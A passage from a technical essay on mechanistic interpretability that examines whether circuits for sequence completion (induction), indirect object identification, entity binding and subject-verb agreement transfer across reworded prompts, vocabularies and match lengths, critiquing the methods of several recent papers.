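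The usual reply is that an easy test can still be useful. If a method can't find induction heads in a two-layer model, where researchers have traced the connections from the weights, there is little reason to trust it on something less familiar. That is a good reason to use the task to rule out methods, but passing it shows only that a method can handle one simple mechanism.

Researchers can also make the task harder and still know the correct answer. They can put more text between the two copies, as Xu did, or add a second place where the same token leads to a different continuation, as Rai and colleagues did with Hanna and John. Because a program writes the prompts, researchers can adjust the difficulty gradually and see where a method starts to fail.

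## Which changes of wording keep a repetition and which destroy it

A circuit found on one set of prompts may explain only those prompts. Researchers can check this by rewording the prompts without changing the task, then testing whether the same circuit still works. Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of their four tasks for this purpose. They varied the complexity of the prompts, their syntax and their domain, which mostly means their vocabulary:

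| Task | Complexity | Syntax | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Two people, three people, or an extra sentence | Either name first; active or passive | Names, or labels such as "Person X" |
| Entity binding | Two to eight boxes | Which box the question is about; commas or full stops | Boxes with letters or with colours |
| Arithmetic | Two or three numbers | Three ways of wording the question | Symbols or words |
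| Sequence completion | One, two or three tokens to match | None | None |

In an entity binding task, the model gets a prompt such as "The key is in box D, the cup is in box C. Box D contains the" and should predict "key".

Sequence completion is the only task with no variants in syntax or domain. An appendix to the first version of the paper, from May 2026, gives the reason that no such variation "preserves the task's repetition structure". But a table in that version describes the same combinations as "not yet evaluated", which suggests that someone could still evaluate them. A later version gives no reason and says only that the task varies in complexity.

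Rewording a sequence completion prompt produces a different task only when it changes one copy of the sequence and not the other. Researchers can therefore test the circuit on prompts reworded in other ways.

### The argument for leaving the variants out

A fuller version of the argument has three premises:

1. The right answer depends only on which positions hold the same token and on the order of those positions.
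2. Rewording changes which positions hold the same token, or their order.
3. A bare list has no grammar. A sentence can change from active to passive and still describe the same event, but a list of names has nothing that could stay fixed while its word order changes.

If these are all true, rewording the prompt changes or removes its answer, so a circuit that fails on the reworded prompt has failed at a different task.

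The task's definition makes the correct answer depend only on the repeated tokens and their order. A model may also use information it learned in training about particular words, but this doesn't change the correct answer.

Only some changes of wording disturb the repetition. The table below applies several changes to the running prompt, and to a few other prompts where a list of names wouldn't work. One-token matching means finding an earlier occurrence of the last token and copying the token that followed it. The right answer is the one the task's definition requires. Where a human reader would probably expect a different answer, the table gives that too.

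| Change | Prompt | Does the repetition survive? | Right answer | Does one-token matching find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary John Sam | Yes | Rachel | Yes |
| New names in both copies | Peter Anna Luke Paul Alice Peter Anna Luke Paul | Yes | Alice | Yes |
| "Samuel" for "Sam" in the last copy | David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary John Samuel | Only before the last name | None; a reader would say Rachel | No |
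| Last copy reversed | David Mary John Sam Rachel Sam John Mary David | Single names only | Mary; a reader might say Rachel | Yes, it finds Mary |
| Last copy reordered, with Sam still last | David Mary John Sam Rachel John Mary David Sam | Single names only | Rachel | Yes |
| Filler between the copies | David Mary John Sam Rachel lamp river David Mary John Sam | Yes | Rachel | Yes |
| A word inserted just before the answer in the first copy | David Mary John Sam and Rachel David Mary John Sam | Yes | and | Yes |
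| A word inserted earlier in the first copy | David Mary and John Sam Rachel David Mary John Sam | In part | Rachel | Yes |
| Small first letter at the end of the last copy | David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary John sam | Only before the last name | None; a reader would say Rachel | No |
| Last copy translated | lamp river under seven green lampe rivière sous sept | No | None; a reader would say "vert" | No |
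| Both copies translated | lampe rivière sous sept vert lampe rivière sous sept | Yes | vert | Yes |
| A repeated sentence | The dog chased the cat. The dog chased the | Yes | cat | Yes |
| The same sentence, passive in both copies | The cat was chased by the dog. The cat was chased by the | Yes | dog | Yes |
| The same sentence, passive in the last copy only | The dog chased the cat. The cat was chased by the | Only in fragments | cat; a reader would say dog | Yes, it finds "cat" |

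### Changes to every copy

The repetition is complete whenever both copies change in the same way, whether the change is new names, a translation or a passive sentence.

Consistently renaming the tokens keeps a repetition, because repetition structure is defined only by which positions hold equal tokens. The correct answer is renamed in the same way.

The passive sentence has more tokens than the active one, so it isn't a renaming and its repetition structure is different. The right answer is "dog" instead of "cat". But the two copies still match, so completing the second is still sequence completion.

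Renaming has to be one-to-one as well as consistent. Suppose an editor replaces both John and Sam with Paul:

David Mary Paul Paul Rachel David Mary Paul Paul.

The last Paul now matches three earlier Pauls. Paul follows two of them and Rachel follows one, so one-token matching favours Paul. Matching two tokens still finds Rachel, because only Rachel follows "Paul Paul". Ordinary editing can cause the same problem, such as replacing both "big" and "large" with "great" throughout a text.

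Punctuation can make the task harder without breaking the repetition. With a comma after every name, the prompt becomes

David, Mary, John, Sam, Rachel, David, Mary, John, Sam,

and the current token is now a comma. Eight earlier commas match it, and only one of them comes before Rachel. If each match adds 5 to the attention score, as in the earlier examples, the prompt's 18 positions give Rachel a weight of

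e⁵ / (8e⁵ + 10) = 148.4 / 1,197 ≈ 0.12.

A head that also matches the token before the comma gives Rachel another 5, and the weight becomes

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 7e⁵ + 10) = 22,026 / 23,075 ≈ 0.95.

Completing the plain list requires matching one token, but completing the list with commas requires matching two. A reader would hardly notice the difference. The repetition is intact in both lists, and the right answer is Rachel in both, but a circuit that works on the plain list could fail on the list with commas because it matches too few tokens.

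### Changes to one copy

One-sided changes alter the repetition structure, but many of them don't change the answer. For example, the token at any one of the running prompt's nine positions can be replaced with a name that occurs nowhere else in the prompt. Replacing either Sam makes one-token matching fail. Replacing Rachel changes the answer to the new name, which the model can still find. Replacing the token at any of the other six positions affects neither the answer nor one-token matching.

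Prompts that need a longer match are easier to break. In "David Mary Hanna Sam Tom David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary Hanna Sam", replacing either Hanna removes the evidence for preferring Tom to Rachel. Replacing the first Sam also produces a tie if each match counts equally, because Tom still has the match on Hanna and Rachel has the match on Sam. Replacing the last Sam does less harm, because Tom still has the match on Hanna and Rachel has none. A head that adds up both comparisons would then give Tom a weight of about 0.92.

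Replacing "Sam" with "Samuel" needn't stop every induction head from working. In the running prompt, the earlier names still match, so a head that compares the token before the current one could use "John" to find "Rachel". It takes experiments to tell whether trained models do this, or whether they treat "Samuel" and "Sam" as similar enough to match.

Inserting "and" before Rachel in the first copy is an unusual one-sided change because it creates no mismatch. The last copy stops at Sam, before the point where the extra word would appear. The prompt is still a perfect repetition, but the next token is now "and". A researcher who still counted Rachel as the right answer would mark a correct completion as a failure.

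Making a sentence passive only in its last copy is a more serious problem for one-token matching. In "The dog chased the cat. The cat was chased by the", the only earlier lowercase "the" comes before "cat", so the head copies "cat". This is correct by the definition of sequence completion, but a reader who understands the first sentence expects "dog". Predicting "dog" is more useful than completing the sequence, though it would count as an error on a test of induction.

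A barely visible change can also alter only one copy. If the last copy in the running prompt puts Sam in quotation marks, the name follows a quotation mark instead of a space, so its token may differ from the earlier one even though the name looks the same.

The copying half of the mechanism may tolerate such differences better than exact matching does. In the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, copying heads also raised the logits of tokens similar to the copied one, though by less. They suggest that these similar tokens might include forms of the same word that differ in capitalization or in having a space in front. A head like this could attend to "Rachel" without a space and still make "Rachel" with a space more likely. But this helps only after the head has found the right position, and if the difference is in "Sam", the query and the keys have to treat the two forms as alike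 for the head to find it.

One of the entity binding variants happens to change the capitalisation between mentions. The prompt introduces a "purple box", and its last sentence begins "Purple box contains the". The version with letters has no such change, because the label D is a capital both times. With eight boxes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still answered 98.8 per cent of the colour prompts correctly and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 98.0 per cent. The changed capital evidently doesn't stop these models from connecting the two mentions, although entity binding may not use the same heads as sequence completion.

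Someone who designs a dataset can reword every copy of a phrase in the same way, which preserves the repetition. The argument that rewording breaks repetition probably seems convincing because a writer who makes a point twice usually words it differently the second time.

### Variants that sequence completion could have had

A bare list has no grammar, but it doesn't follow that reordering it breaks the repetition. If both copies of the running list change order in the same way, the prompt might become

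Mary Sam David John Rachel Mary Sam David John,

and the answer is still Rachel. One can get exactly this prompt by renaming: David becomes Mary, Mary becomes Sam, John becomes David and Sam becomes John. If a program draws names at random in any order, it will produce such prompts anyway. A separate "reordered" variant of a random list would therefore be pointless, because it would be the same dataset again.

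Researchers who want to vary syntax can repeat sentences instead of lists. The active and passive prompts in the table differ in grammar, and each contains a repetition. With ordinary sentences, though, a model might predict "cat" after "The dog chased the" without using the first copy. To control for this, an experimenter could use unlikely nouns, as in "The lamp chased the river", or check how often the model gives the same answer when the first copy is missing.

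The syntax axis that Rai and colleagues use for other tasks also covers more than grammar. They define it as word order or target position, and eight of their entity binding variants differ only in which of eight boxes the question is about. The equivalent in sequence completion is to stop the last copy at a different place, as in "David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary", where the answer is John. With five names, the copy can stop at four places. Their entity binding prompts also vary between commas and full stops, and a list can vary in the same way.

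The domain is even easier to vary. The list can contain colours, animals, letters or random tokens, since each is a consistent renaming of the list of names. Letters should be in random order, because after "A B C D A B C" a model could answer "D" from the alphabet alone. The items should also be single tokens, or at least have the same number of tokens in every list, so that tokenization doesn't cause differences in results.

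The paper's reason is odder when set beside the variants that Rai and colleagues did build. Their three sequence completion datasets require the model to match one, two or three tokens. Written as repetition structures, the printed examples are:

| Tokens to match | Repetition structure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 2 3 4 5 1 2 3 4 5 1 2 3 4 | 5 |
| Two | 1 2 3 4 5 1 2 6 4 7 1 2 3 4 | 5 |
| Three | 1 2 3 4 5 1 6 3 4 7 1 2 3 4 | 5 |

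The variants in the dataset all have different repetition structures. A change of vocabulary, which the paper rules out, would have left the structure unchanged.

Rai and colleagues may have used "repetition structure" more loosely, perhaps to mean only that the end of the prompt repeats an earlier stretch. All three of their datasets meet that condition, but a list of colours would too. They may also have been thinking only of one-sided changes. In that case the reason makes sense, but it doesn't cover the variants that another researcher would naturally try.

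Nine of the paper's 136 comparisons between variants concern sequence completion, and all nine are about the length of the match. They don't show whether a circuit found with names also works with colours or sentences. This gap comes from the choice of datasets, not from the task.

### Why indirect object identification survives reordering

Indirect object identification also depends on a repeated token, yet its prompts can be reworded a lot without changing the answer. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is Mary, and it is still Mary if the sentence begins "When John and Mary". GPT-2 small correctly answered 98.8 per cent of prompts that named the indirect object first and 99.6 per cent of those that named the subject first.

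The order of the two names doesn't matter because the model can answer by finding the name that occurs only once. What stands next to that name is irrelevant. In sequence completion, what stands next to the matching token is the answer. If Sam and Rachel change places in the first copy, the prompt becomes

David Mary John Rachel Sam David Mary John Sam,

and the token after the earlier Sam is now David. The same five names are present and the last copy is untouched, but the right answer has changed.

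Changing only one occurrence of a repeated name damages both sequence completion and indirect object identification. If the second John becomes Peter, as in the counterfactual prompts described earlier, no single answer is right. Indirect object identification is more robust than sequence completion only to changes of order.

The passive variant shows how little the answer depends on the meaning of the sentence. Rai and colleagues write that this variant preserves the roles of giver and recipient, but it actually reverses them. John gives the drink in "John gave a drink to Mary" but receives it in "John was given a drink by Mary". A passive that kept the roles would read "a drink was given by John to". The answer is Mary in both the active prompt and the variant because her name hasn't yet been repeated. GPT-2 small was right on 94.8 per cent of the passive prompts.

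Counting names doesn't identify the right answer in every variant. In one, an extra sentence describes Mary talking on the phone, and then John gives a drink to someone. Mary and John have now each occurred twice, so the model needs another cue, such as which name came last. GPT-2 small's accuracy fell to 68.4 per cent, while the two larger models stayed above 99. The small model may rely on counting, or longer and more crowded prompts may be harder for it. The second explanation would also fit its even lower accuracy, 60.8 per cent, with three people, where counting does identify the right name.

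Changing names to labels complicates the comparison further. The labelled version introduces "Person X" and "Person Y" and ends "Person X gave a drink to Person", with the answer Y. The earlier uses of "Person" are followed by X, then Y, then X again, so one-token matching would wrongly favour X. With ordinary names, the same matching leads to "the" and favours neither person.

So this change of domain alters the repetition structure, even though that structure was the reason sequence completion had no such variant. Circuits from the named and labelled versions failed to transfer in either direction in all three models, but the cause could be the new vocabulary, the extra repeated word or both. Replacing Mary and John with two single-token words from another category would have tested vocabulary alone.

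In the entity-binding example with the key in box D, swapping the two statements about the boxes does not change the answer, because each object moves with its label. Swapping only the labels does change it. The label in the question must also match one of the earlier boxes, so changing D to F in the last sentence leaves the question without an answer.

Arithmetic doesn't need repetition. "10 + 50 =" and "How much is 10 plus 50?" have the same answer because the numbers and the operation are the same. Changing the words around the numbers therefore doesn't affect the answer if the operation stays the same, but changing one of the numbers does.

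### A task that depends on a grammatical feature

Subject-verb agreement is a useful contrast because its circuit has survived most of the rewording that researchers have tried. The task is to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a circuit of only 18 MLP neurons and one attention head for this task in Pythia 1B.

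Ten of the neurons act at the subject, where they strengthen the signal for singular or plural. The head, which is in a later layer, carries that signal to the last position, where the other eight neurons adjust the prediction of the verb. Yao and colleagues found the circuit using sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, such as "to the cabinet".

They tested it by measuring the difference in log probability between the right and wrong verb forms. The intact model prefers the right one by 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1. When they replaced the circuit's activations with averages, the preference fell to 0.76. The circuit's necessity is the share of the preference that disappeared:

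(3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 ≈ 0.78.

They also replaced the activations with those from the matching sentence with the other number, for example putting activations for "keys" into the sentence about one key. The preference moved from 3.48 to −2.29, so the model now favoured the wrong verb. Changing the subject itself would have moved it to −3.48, so the circuit's sufficiency is

(3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) ≈ 0.83.

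This measure differs from faithfulness because it changes the circuit and leaves the rest of the model alone. It also doesn't require researchers to decide what counts as "everything else", which is difficult when the circuit is a few neurons.

The same circuit worked about as well on sentences that played no part in finding it:

| What comes between subject and verb | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
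| Prepositional phrase (used to find the circuit) | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause with the subject as its subject | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with the subject as its object | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

In "The key that opens the doors", the key is the subject of the relative clause, while in "The key that the guards carry" it is the object. Yao and colleagues report that the circuit holds for new subjects and verbs, and that activations from one type of sentence can control the verb in another. Activations from sentences with nothing between subject and verb worked poorly for this.

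These sentences differ in vocabulary, length and grammar, but each has a singular or plural subject, and the verb only has to agree with that subject in number. The subject doesn't have to occur twice or be a particular distance from the verb. Changing "key" to "lock" therefore leaves the answer the same, while changing "key" to "keys" switches it from a singular verb to a plural one.

Agreement also needs much less information at the last position. Yao and colleagues found that a single direction in the head's output had about as much effect as the whole output, with a necessity of 71 per cent for the direction and 67 per cent for the whole output. One direction is enough to distinguish singular from plural, but an induction head has to distinguish between tens of thousands of possible tokens, and moving along one fixed direction would always raise or lower the same logits.

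The comparison is limited because the researchers chose some of the 18 neurons by hand, built the circuit for one model, and tested only English. They don't claim that the circuit is the whole mechanism, since another head also carries some of the signal.

The agreement circuit also failed one of the simpler tests, in which an adverb was added to the end of each sentence. In a sentence such as "The key to the cabinet usually", the right verb is still "is", but the circuit no longer accounts for the model's behaviour. A circuit may therefore fail to transfer even when a change of wording preserves the right answer, as consistent renaming does in sequence completion.

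## Whether the same circuit handles different vocabularies and longer matches

Renaming words consistently leaves a prompt's pattern of repetition unchanged, but a trained model may still use different components for different words, because common words appear far more often in its training data than rare ones. Longer matches may also use different components, since choosing between Tom and Rachel takes more information than a single matching name provides. Researchers can test both possibilities by finding a circuit on one set of prompts and measuring how well it works on another.

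### Symbols left out of training

The extreme case is a token that never occurred in training. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) formalises this case with template tasks. A template is a pattern with placeholders, such as print("α") with the answer α, and each example fills the placeholders with particular symbols. The network trains on examples that use one alphabet and is tested on symbols outside it. Memorising the training examples doesn't help with new symbols, so the network can succeed only if it has learned a relation between symbols.

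The paper's examples include both halves of induction, matching and copying. The matching task is to judge whether two symbols are equal, as in AA, or distinct, as in AB, and the copying task is the print template. The full sequence completion task is the template α β γ δ ε α β γ δ, with the answer ε.

A head can find a new token and still fail to copy it. Copying would work, however, if the head's value and output matrices together returned every trained token's vector unchanged. In a residual stream of 768 numbers, if 768 of those vectors are linearly independent, any new token's vector is a weighted sum of them. Because the matrices are linear, they would return that sum unchanged too.

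If a model has separate matrices for turning tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, it might fail to predict a token it never saw in training, even if the induction head attends to the right place and reads the token there. The token's logit depends on output weights that training adjusted only to make that token less likely, since it was never the right answer. A rare token should be less of a problem, because the model has had some training on it.

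### Copying common and less common words

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) introduced a task for studying this question, Literal Sequence Copying. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) used it to look for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has five random tokens, a target, ten other random tokens, and then the first five again. The model should supply the target. If the first sixteen tokens are numbered in order, the prompt is 1 to 16 followed by 1 to 5, and the answer is 6. Those sixteen tokens are all different, so matching the last token alone is enough to find the answer.

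They sorted tokens into bands by how often each occurs in the Pile, the text on which Pythia was trained. Within each band, the most common token occurs about 3.5 times as often as the least common. Across the four bands in the main study, the ratio is about 150. To separate frequency from other properties, they kept only lowercase whole words and gave every band the same mix of word lengths, which left 703 words per band. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. Any prompt in the study can be turned into any other by replacing each distinct word with a different one wherever it appears.

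Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the earlier paper found copying to be less accurate for rare tokens, even though the task requires only pattern matching. In their own results, the smallest model shows this clearly. It answered 30.1 per cent of prompts correctly for the least common band of tokens and 67.0 per cent for the most common. The four larger models answered at least 92.9 per cent correctly in every band, and frequency had no statistically significant effect on any of them.

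The results for larger models apply to fairly ordinary words. The researchers left out the rarest 1 per cent of tokens. The lowest remaining frequency band had only 97 suitable words, so they analysed it separately, without matching word lengths. They also left out word fragments, digits and punctuation. Fragments might rely more than whole words do on the single-token copying heads that Feucht and colleagues describe.

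Pythia 1B completed more than 90 per cent of the 21-token prompts with five repeated tokens here, but only 4.05 per cent of Xu's prompts. This supports the earlier explanation that Xu's accuracies were low because the prompts were unusually hard.

### Circuits with different edges

Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, which cuts an edge if replacing the signal on it barely changes the model's predictions. They took the replacement signals from a second prompt, in which random tokens from the same band replaced the last five. They ran the search three times for each of the five conditions in each of the five models, with new words and prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits.

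In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy on its own condition. These circuits used an average of 2.8 to 12.3 per cent of the edges, depending on the model. When the researchers removed only the circuit, accuracy fell to zero or, in six cases, to at most one correct answer in 225.

The overlap between two circuits in the table below is the number of edges they share, divided by the number that appear in either:

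| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy, own condition | Circuit accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from different word-frequency bands have an overlap of only 0.37, but repeating the search within one band gives an overlap of only 0.39. Nearly all the difference would therefore be there without any change of vocabulary, so the low overlap between bands doesn't by itself show that the model handles common and less common words differently. The small remainder is statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency does affect which edges the search selects.

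Redundancy can explain how such different circuits work equally well. Suppose two heads both copy the answer and either is enough. If ACDC tests the first head's connection first, it removes that connection because doing so changes little. The second head is then indispensable, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested the second head first, it would have kept the first instead. Singh and colleagues found redundant induction heads like these in a small trained model.

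The parts that recur in every condition include the familiar induction mechanism. In Pythia 1.4B, they include all 25 heads that attend from the last position to the answer. In all five models, these shared parts contain more previous-token heads than expected by chance, and fewer heads that attend mostly to the starting token.

Yet the edges found in all five conditions recover only 67 per cent of the complete circuits' accuracy in Pythia 160M and 14 per cent in Pythia 1.4B. Edges found in at least three conditions close at least 99 per cent of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions probably discards useful edges because one of the five searches happened to select a substitute.

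The researchers also tested whether the remaining edges do something special for one band. They started with the edges common to all conditions, added the edges they call band-specific, and compared the gain on that band with the gain on the others. In Pythia 1.4B, the addition raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on its own band and 73.3 on the others. They call the ratio of the two gains transfer efficiency, and here it is

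73.3 / 75.6 ≈ 0.97.

It ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. Edges found only with one vocabulary seem at first to help nearly as much with another.

The researchers probably added every edge in a band's circuit outside the common edges, not just those unique to that band, which restores the complete circuit. In every model, the gain on a band's own prompts equals, to two decimal places, the whole difference in performance between the common edges and the complete circuit. This would be a strange coincidence if the added edges were only those found in a single condition, especially as the paper elsewhere attributes the difference to edges that most conditions share. If the complete circuit was restored, the experiment repeats the finding that whole circuits transfer and shows nothing further about edges unique to one band.

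Transfer was good on average, but it also depended on direction. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from the two less common bands scored 92.1 per cent on the two more common ones, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7 per cent on the less common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since circuits found with less common words keep slightly more edges (3.2 per cent in the least common band against 2.5 per cent in the most common). That is plausible, but researchers still can't assume that a circuit found with common words will work as well with rarer ones.

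The circuits found in Pythia 160M do not depend on one fixed distance between the copies. The circuit found on prompts with ten tokens between the copies scored 92.4 per cent on those prompts and 88.9 per cent on prompts without the ten tokens. The circuit found on the shorter prompts scored 82.7 per cent on them and 80.4 per cent on the longer ones.

A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99 across three bands. In that study, circuits found with less common nouns were not consistently larger, so the size difference seems specific to the copying task.

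### Whether the tests could have found a difference

When a study finds no difference, it helps to know that its methods would have detected one if it existed. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the last token. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table it had memorised.

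Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads in the later layers damaged only the copying, and removing the MLPs in those layers damaged only the memorised answers. In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. When tested on the other rule, a circuit chose correctly between the two candidate answers only 58 per cent of the time.

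The procedure can therefore detect a difference as large as the one between attention heads and MLPs. This control doesn't show that the procedure would also detect a subtler difference, such as one between two sets of copying heads.

The main search's second prompt also leaves half the mechanism untested. Its equivalent for the running example would be "David Mary John Sam Rachel Tom Anna Luke Paul". The first five tokens match the original, and later tokens can't affect earlier positions in these models, so the key at Rachel's position still represents "after Sam". A circuit could omit the link from the previous-token head to that key without affecting the result, because the replacement signal would supply the same key. The searches and transfer tests therefore examine how the last copy forms its query and how the answer reaches the output, but they can't show whether the model prepares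 the keys in the first copy differently for different words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their replacements directly change only the last five positions. They also analyze the weights and report that heads attending to the answer have stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers do. This weight analysis is good evidence that the standard mechanism exists in these models, though it doesn't compare vocabularies.

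They repeated the comparison, replacing the signals from the second prompt with average signals. Averaging removes the identity of the tokens at every position, including those in the first copy, so this version covers the half that the earlier comparison missed. Transfer efficiency was still 96 per cent in Pythia 160M, but it fell to between 66 and 84 per cent in the three largest models, where the gain was 5 to 7 points larger on a band's own prompts than on others. None of these differences was statistically significant. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because the shared edges alone scored almost nothing in those models when average signals were used.

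This also weakens their explanation of a small advantage in the main results, where adding the band's edges helped its own prompts by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others, a significant difference in all five models. They suggest that the replacement signals caused this advantage, because it disappeared when they set removed signals to zero. But zeroing reduced the models with 410 million or more parameters to near-chance accuracy, which left almost no room for an advantage to appear. The study was also designed to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, so it rules out a large benefit from a matching vocabulary more convincingly than a small one.

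Another experiment took the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted stream at least 94 per cent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two bands were the same. The researchers treat this as causal evidence that the internal representations are interchangeable. However, they report the result at the layer where the swap works best, which in three of the five models is at the very end of the network. By then the model has already computed its answer, so the swap mostly transfers a finished prediction, and two different ways of finding the answer could both pass the test.

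Frequency does have one clear effect inside the models, which is that predictions settle later for less common words. When the researchers read off a prediction after each layer, it settled on the final answer 78 to 90 per cent of the way through the network for less common words and 61 to 72 per cent of the way through for more common ones. They don't know why. Both groups of words could still share a circuit that needs more layers to finish for the less common ones, but the delay shows that the processing isn't identical.

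ACDC keeps or cuts an edge at every position at once, so if two vocabularies used the same edge at different positions, their circuits would look the same. The circuits also treat each head or MLP as a unit, so they wouldn't show whether different information passes through the same unit for different words.

### Keeping components instead of edges

How researchers score a circuit affects how complete it appears. A head can send its output to many later components, and a circuit may include only a few of those connections, or edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit, while source-level evaluation keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one is in the circuit. If a circuit includes 3 of a head's 100 outgoing edges, source-level evaluation keeps all 100.

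In Pythia 1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions give about 12 per cent accuracy at edge level. Source-level evaluation adds 85 percentage points, which makes this incomplete set of edges look nearly perfect. In the smallest model, it adds 22 points to the accuracy of the common edges. A complete circuit in Pythia 1.4B already scores 88 per cent at edge level, so source-level evaluation can add at most 12 points.

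Source-level evaluation is reasonable for claims that only say a certain group of heads is sufficient, but it is misleading for claims about how those heads connect. This matters for induction because the proposed mechanism is largely a connection between two heads.

### Matching one, two or three tokens

Rai and colleagues call their three sequence completion datasets 2-gram, 3-gram and 4-gram, and write that a k-gram prompt repeats a base sequence of k tokens. But all three of their printed examples arrange the names in groups of five. The number in each label seems to count the names to match (one, two or three) plus the answer. The examples are the better guide because they show what a model would read.

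All three models did worse as the match grew longer:

| Names to match | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (2-gram) | 100% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Two (3-gram) | 86.4% | 60.8% | 94.0% |
| Three (4-gram) | 65.0% | 52.4% | 80.8% |

These accuracies suggest that the models use more than the last name. On the harder prompts, a model that matched only "Sam" and chose at random between Tom and Rachel would be right at most half the time. GPT-2 small and Llama score well above that. Qwen scores 52.4 per cent. It was right on only 65.8 per cent of the easiest prompts, so choosing at random on the harder ones would give it about half that, or 33 per cent. However, both printed examples of harder prompts have the right answer in the first group. If the whole dataset does too, a preference for earlier occurrences could also raise the score.

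To test transfer, Rai and colleagues found a circuit on each version and measured its faithfulness on the others. They compared it with the circuit found on the version being tested:

shortfall = f(own circuit) − f(transferred circuit).

They counted a shortfall as a failure only if it was larger than they would expect from the choice of test prompts. To estimate that variation, they repeatedly drew two random samples, with replacement, from the same 200 test prompts and recorded the difference between their faithfulness scores. They took the 95th percentile of these differences for each of the two versions, and a shortfall had to exceed the larger value.

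Across all four tasks, the 136 pairs of variants divided as follows:

| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Sequence completion is the only task in which every pair transferred both ways. But the nine pairs are three comparisons repeated in three models, and they vary only the length of the match. Some variants of the other tasks differ much more from each other, so the table doesn't show that sequence completion circuits are more robust.

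The individual scores show how little the choice of circuit mattered:

| Model | Circuit found on prompts that match | Faithfulness, one name | Two names | Three names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | One name | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small | Two names | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 small | Three names | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | One name | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Two names | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
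| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Three names | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | One name | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Two names | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Three names | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

A circuit tested on prompts other than those it was found on is at most 0.02 less faithful than the circuit found on the test prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on one-name prompts is more faithful on three-name prompts (0.89) than the circuit found on three-name prompts (0.82). But successful transfer means only that a circuit does about as well as the one found on the test prompts. In Qwen, all three circuits leave more than 40 per cent of the gap unexplained on the easiest prompts.

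It might seem surprising that a circuit found on one-name prompts can handle three names. But those prompts contain two complete lists before the broken one, so the last four names all match, and the model can use a longer match even though it doesn't need one. Heads that compare earlier names may therefore already be in the circuit. A better test of whether single-token matching extends to longer matches would start from a prompt such as

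David Mary John Sam Rachel Peter Anna Luke Sam,

where only "Sam" matches. A circuit found there would have less reason to include heads for longer matches, and its failure on the harder prompts would be informative.

The scores also don't show that the circuits could complete the lists by themselves, because Rai and colleagues' measure compares the answer with only a few other names. A circuit can rank Rachel above David, Mary, John and Sam while ranking some other token first. Rai and colleagues use EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching. In the Pythia models above 70 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits of the same size as those from ACDC gave the right answer at most 15 per cent of the time. The models and prompts differ, but this low accuracy is compatible with Rai and colleagues' scores.

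Measuring variation only across test prompts also makes some transfer failures look more certain than they are. For a GPT-2 small circuit found and tested on one-name prompts, Rai and colleagues report 0.70 in this experiment and 0.60 in their experiment on mixed tasks, with the same method and circuit size. That 10-point difference exceeds the variation they estimated for the model on this task, which was at most 5.5 points. Their estimate covers the choice of test prompts but not the effect of rerunning the search on new prompts. Some of the one-way failures in other tasks may therefore come from unstable searches, though this doesn't threaten the nine successes.

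### From transfer to a single mechanism

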